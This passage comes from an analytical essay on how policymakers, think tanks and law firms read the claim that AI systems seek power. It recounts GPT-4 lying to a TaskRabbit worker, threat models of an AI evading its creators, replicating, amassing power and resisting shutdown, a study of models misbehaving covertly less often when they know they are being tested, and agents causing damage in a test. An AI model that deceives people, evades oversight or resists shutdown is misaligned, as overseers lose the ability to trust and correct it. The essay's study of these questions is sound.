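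The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University ties the risk to product development. CSET's summary of *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* describes the risks from advancing AI as novel and "likely significant", and predicts that they will grow as developers give language models tools, memory, better planning and ways to interact with other systems. A reader could accept this forecast about capability and still doubt that the systems would seek power.

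The policy paper *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) is more explicit. It describes loss of control as an event in which an AI evades its creators, then acquires resources "to replicate itself and amass power". It presents this as one of two ways AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of a natural disaster. The other is helping malicious people build weapons of mass destruction. As in the British government's 2023 annex, the AI seeks power, and the passage does not explain why.

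The same paper states that the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, acknowledges both threats. This shows only how the paper's writers interpreted the framework.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, uses the term in its titles. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* openly argues that the risk is severe, but it says that advanced systems "may" develop dangerous long-term goals and "may" seek power to achieve them. *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* concedes that the evidence is "far from conclusive" and comes largely from tests. So writers who use the term are not necessarily more certain than those who avoid it. The least hedged statement in this section, about amassing power, comes from an emergency-planning paper.

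### The retelling of the CAPTCHA story

The test of GPT-4 reached some policy readers through the press. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a March 2023 *Business Insider* article for it, rather than OpenAI's system card. The headline was about ChatGPT lying to a TaskRabbit worker about being visually impaired to get help with a CAPTCHA, and did not mention power or resources.

The report says that GPT-4 "hired a TaskRabbit worker" and describes "the system independently determining that deception was the optimal strategy". GPT-4 did come up with the lie itself, but the report leaves out the researcher's help and GPT-4's failure on the wider test. That failure was the more relevant finding, because the report lists unauthorised resource acquisition as a warning sign.

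80,000 Hours opens its article with the same episode, adding that the worker who solved the puzzle received a five-star review and a 10 percent tip. It calls the lie "small" but treats it as an example of how pursuing a goal can lead to deception. The same anecdote introduces this article on power-seeking and supports labels of deception, self-preservation and scheming in a report that never uses the term "power-seeking".

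### Reports of what officials think

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make the most direct claim about policy readers, writing that people in AI policy often see loss of control as "a speculative risk category, closer to science fiction scenarios". Their evidence comes from closed discussions among AI companies, researchers and policy experts, and from two crisis exercises. Participants in the discussions thought that policymakers lacked general awareness of the subject, and the exercises seemed to confirm this. This evidence is not a survey, and it does not show whether policymakers had considered the argument and found it weak or had never heard it.

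People can compare loss of control to science fiction and still take it seriously. The report quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in July 2025 that loss of control was "kind of like the sci-fi movie". He was less worried about it than about misuse, but he called it "a very grave concern if it came to pass".

The same report also claims that policymakers now view loss of control as a genuine national security concern. Its evidence is the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. A bill shows what its sponsors think is worth legislating on, and these two senators can't speak for Congress. The bill's definition of loss of control is also very broad, covering an AI system that subverts its own shutdown as well as one that behaves contrary to instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. A senator could support the bill after hearing about the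 deleted database, without having any view on whether AI systems seek power.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* likewise describes loss of control as having "rapidly become a focal point" for legislators and regulators. Doubt could still be widespread, because people can pay attention to a risk they consider speculative.

*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that delegates at the 2023 Bletchley summit seemed "relatively sanguine" about managing the risk from superintelligence through testing and greater public visibility. A delegate could hold that view and still believe that an untested system might well seek power, but the optimism would then depend on whether tests can reveal that tendency.

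Officials themselves took part in more recent exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, and based them on the International AI Safety Report 2026. The officials played cabinet ministers in a crisis in which criminals were using FlowGPT, an imaginary government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the second half, a freely downloadable rival appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards.

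In this scenario the danger came from criminals, so the officials had no particular reason to discuss whether FlowGPT had aims of its own, and their silence isn't evidence of what they believed. They did worry that they had no reliable, independent way to assess the model and had to trust its developer. That problem would be worse if they had to assess what a model tends to do.

### What two law firms passed on

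Companies often learn about new rules from law firms. BCLP's summary of the EU's Code lists four examples of propensities that can create risk: misalignment with human intent, unreliable performance, lawlessness and discriminatory bias. The summary never uses the terms "power-seeking" or "loss of control", although loss of control is one of the four risks every signatory must assess. It does mention a model's ability to evade human oversight.

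The firm introduced its list with "e.g.", so the omission doesn't mean that its lawyers thought power-seeking unimportant. Bias and unreliability are also more familiar to most clients. Gilbert + Tobin, by contrast, had included "power-seeking" in its summary of the Code's first draft, so whether clients saw the term depended partly on which summary they read.

Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, summarised the International AI Safety Report 2026 for company lawyers. The summary lists loss of control under malfunctions and reports that experts' views on its likelihood "vary widely". It explains that loss of control may occur if systems develop the ability to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown. It leaves out whether a system would use these abilities, a question to which the scientific report gives equal weight. A lawyer who read only the summary would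 not learn that much of the experts' disagreement concerns this propensity.

The table sorts these readers by how they treated the subject they were discussing, which was seldom power-seeking itself.

| Reader | Subject | How they treated it |
|---|---|---|
| *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* | An AI that evades control and amasses power | As an established threat model, though not as a certainty |
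| Inside Privacy | Loss of control | As a dispute among experts |
| People in AI policy, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Loss of control | As speculation |
| Vermeer, in Scientific American | Extinction caused by rogue AI | As close to science fiction, though possible |
| Bletchley delegates, according to CSIS | Superintelligence | As a risk that testing could help manage |
| BCLP | Propensities listed in the EU's Code | Passed over power-seeking |
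| Officials in the exercises by Shamir and colleagues | Criminal misuse of AI | Had no particular reason to raise power-seeking |

None of the table's seven rows contains a policymaker's own statement about whether AI systems would seek power. Two rows give other people's impressions of what policymakers think about broader subjects. The table shows that readings differ, but seven rows are far too few to represent policy readers in general or to show which reading is most common.

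### Whether policy should rest on the claim

Thorstad argues that the "unprecedented level of international concern" about existential risk from AI needs a correspondingly strong argument. The two most prominent arguments for that concern are the case from power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis, roughly the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself far beyond human intelligence. He has challenged the singularity hypothesis, and he finds that the leading versions of the power-seeking argument do not establish the catastrophic claim they need. He puts the burden of proof on those who want governments to act, and doesn't claim to have shown that AI systems will not seek power.

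He gives three examples of the concern: the Bletchley summit, a donation of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, and California's Senate Bill 1047, a predecessor of the law described above. His objection is strongest against the bill, which would have imposed duties on companies. It is weaker against the donation, because a donor can spend private money on a remote possibility without justifying it to voters. It is also weaker against the summit, because a summit costs little and the British government put misuse first in its stated agenda for Bletchley.

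Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more practical objection in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, and they expect companies to hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less important ones. They argue that a system that pursued its instructions recklessly would fail early, and its developers would redesign it. They would prefer governments to build society's resilience to many kinds of failure rather than adopt drastic restrictions to prevent one hypothetical failure.

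One reply is that a system might behave well at the early stages because it recognises them as tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which found that models misbehaved covertly less often when they knew they were being evaluated. The attack on Hugging Face is another difficulty, because the agents did their damage during a test, before any customer had entrusted them with anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that people noticed the attack and OpenAI responded with new monitoring, much as they would predict. Their argument is strongest if early failures are visible and small enough to recover from.

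The case for acting sooner starts with the size of the possible loss. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in *Science*, warns that increases in AI's capabilities and autonomy may soon bring risks including "an irreversible loss of human control". If the loss were irreversible, governments could not wait until it happened to correct their policy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5 percent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority.

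Few people would disagree with that conditional statement, but it is hard to know whether the probability is 5 percent. The figure has no stated source or time period, though it matches Carlsmith's original estimate, which he later raised. A minister who thinks the probability is 0.001 percent can accept the conditional statement and do nothing.

A reliable figure could take a long time to arrive, however. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma". As Inside Privacy explains it, acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave society vulnerable. This is a better guide than a single probability because it accounts for the harm from both mistakes.

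Some policy measures also need stronger evidence than others. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is a relatively small burden and is useful whatever the agents' motives were. Banning a whole class of models because they might seek power would be much more burdensome, and the benefit would depend heavily on whether the forecast was right. Thorstad's demand for a strong argument is reasonable for the ban but would be excessive for incident reporting.
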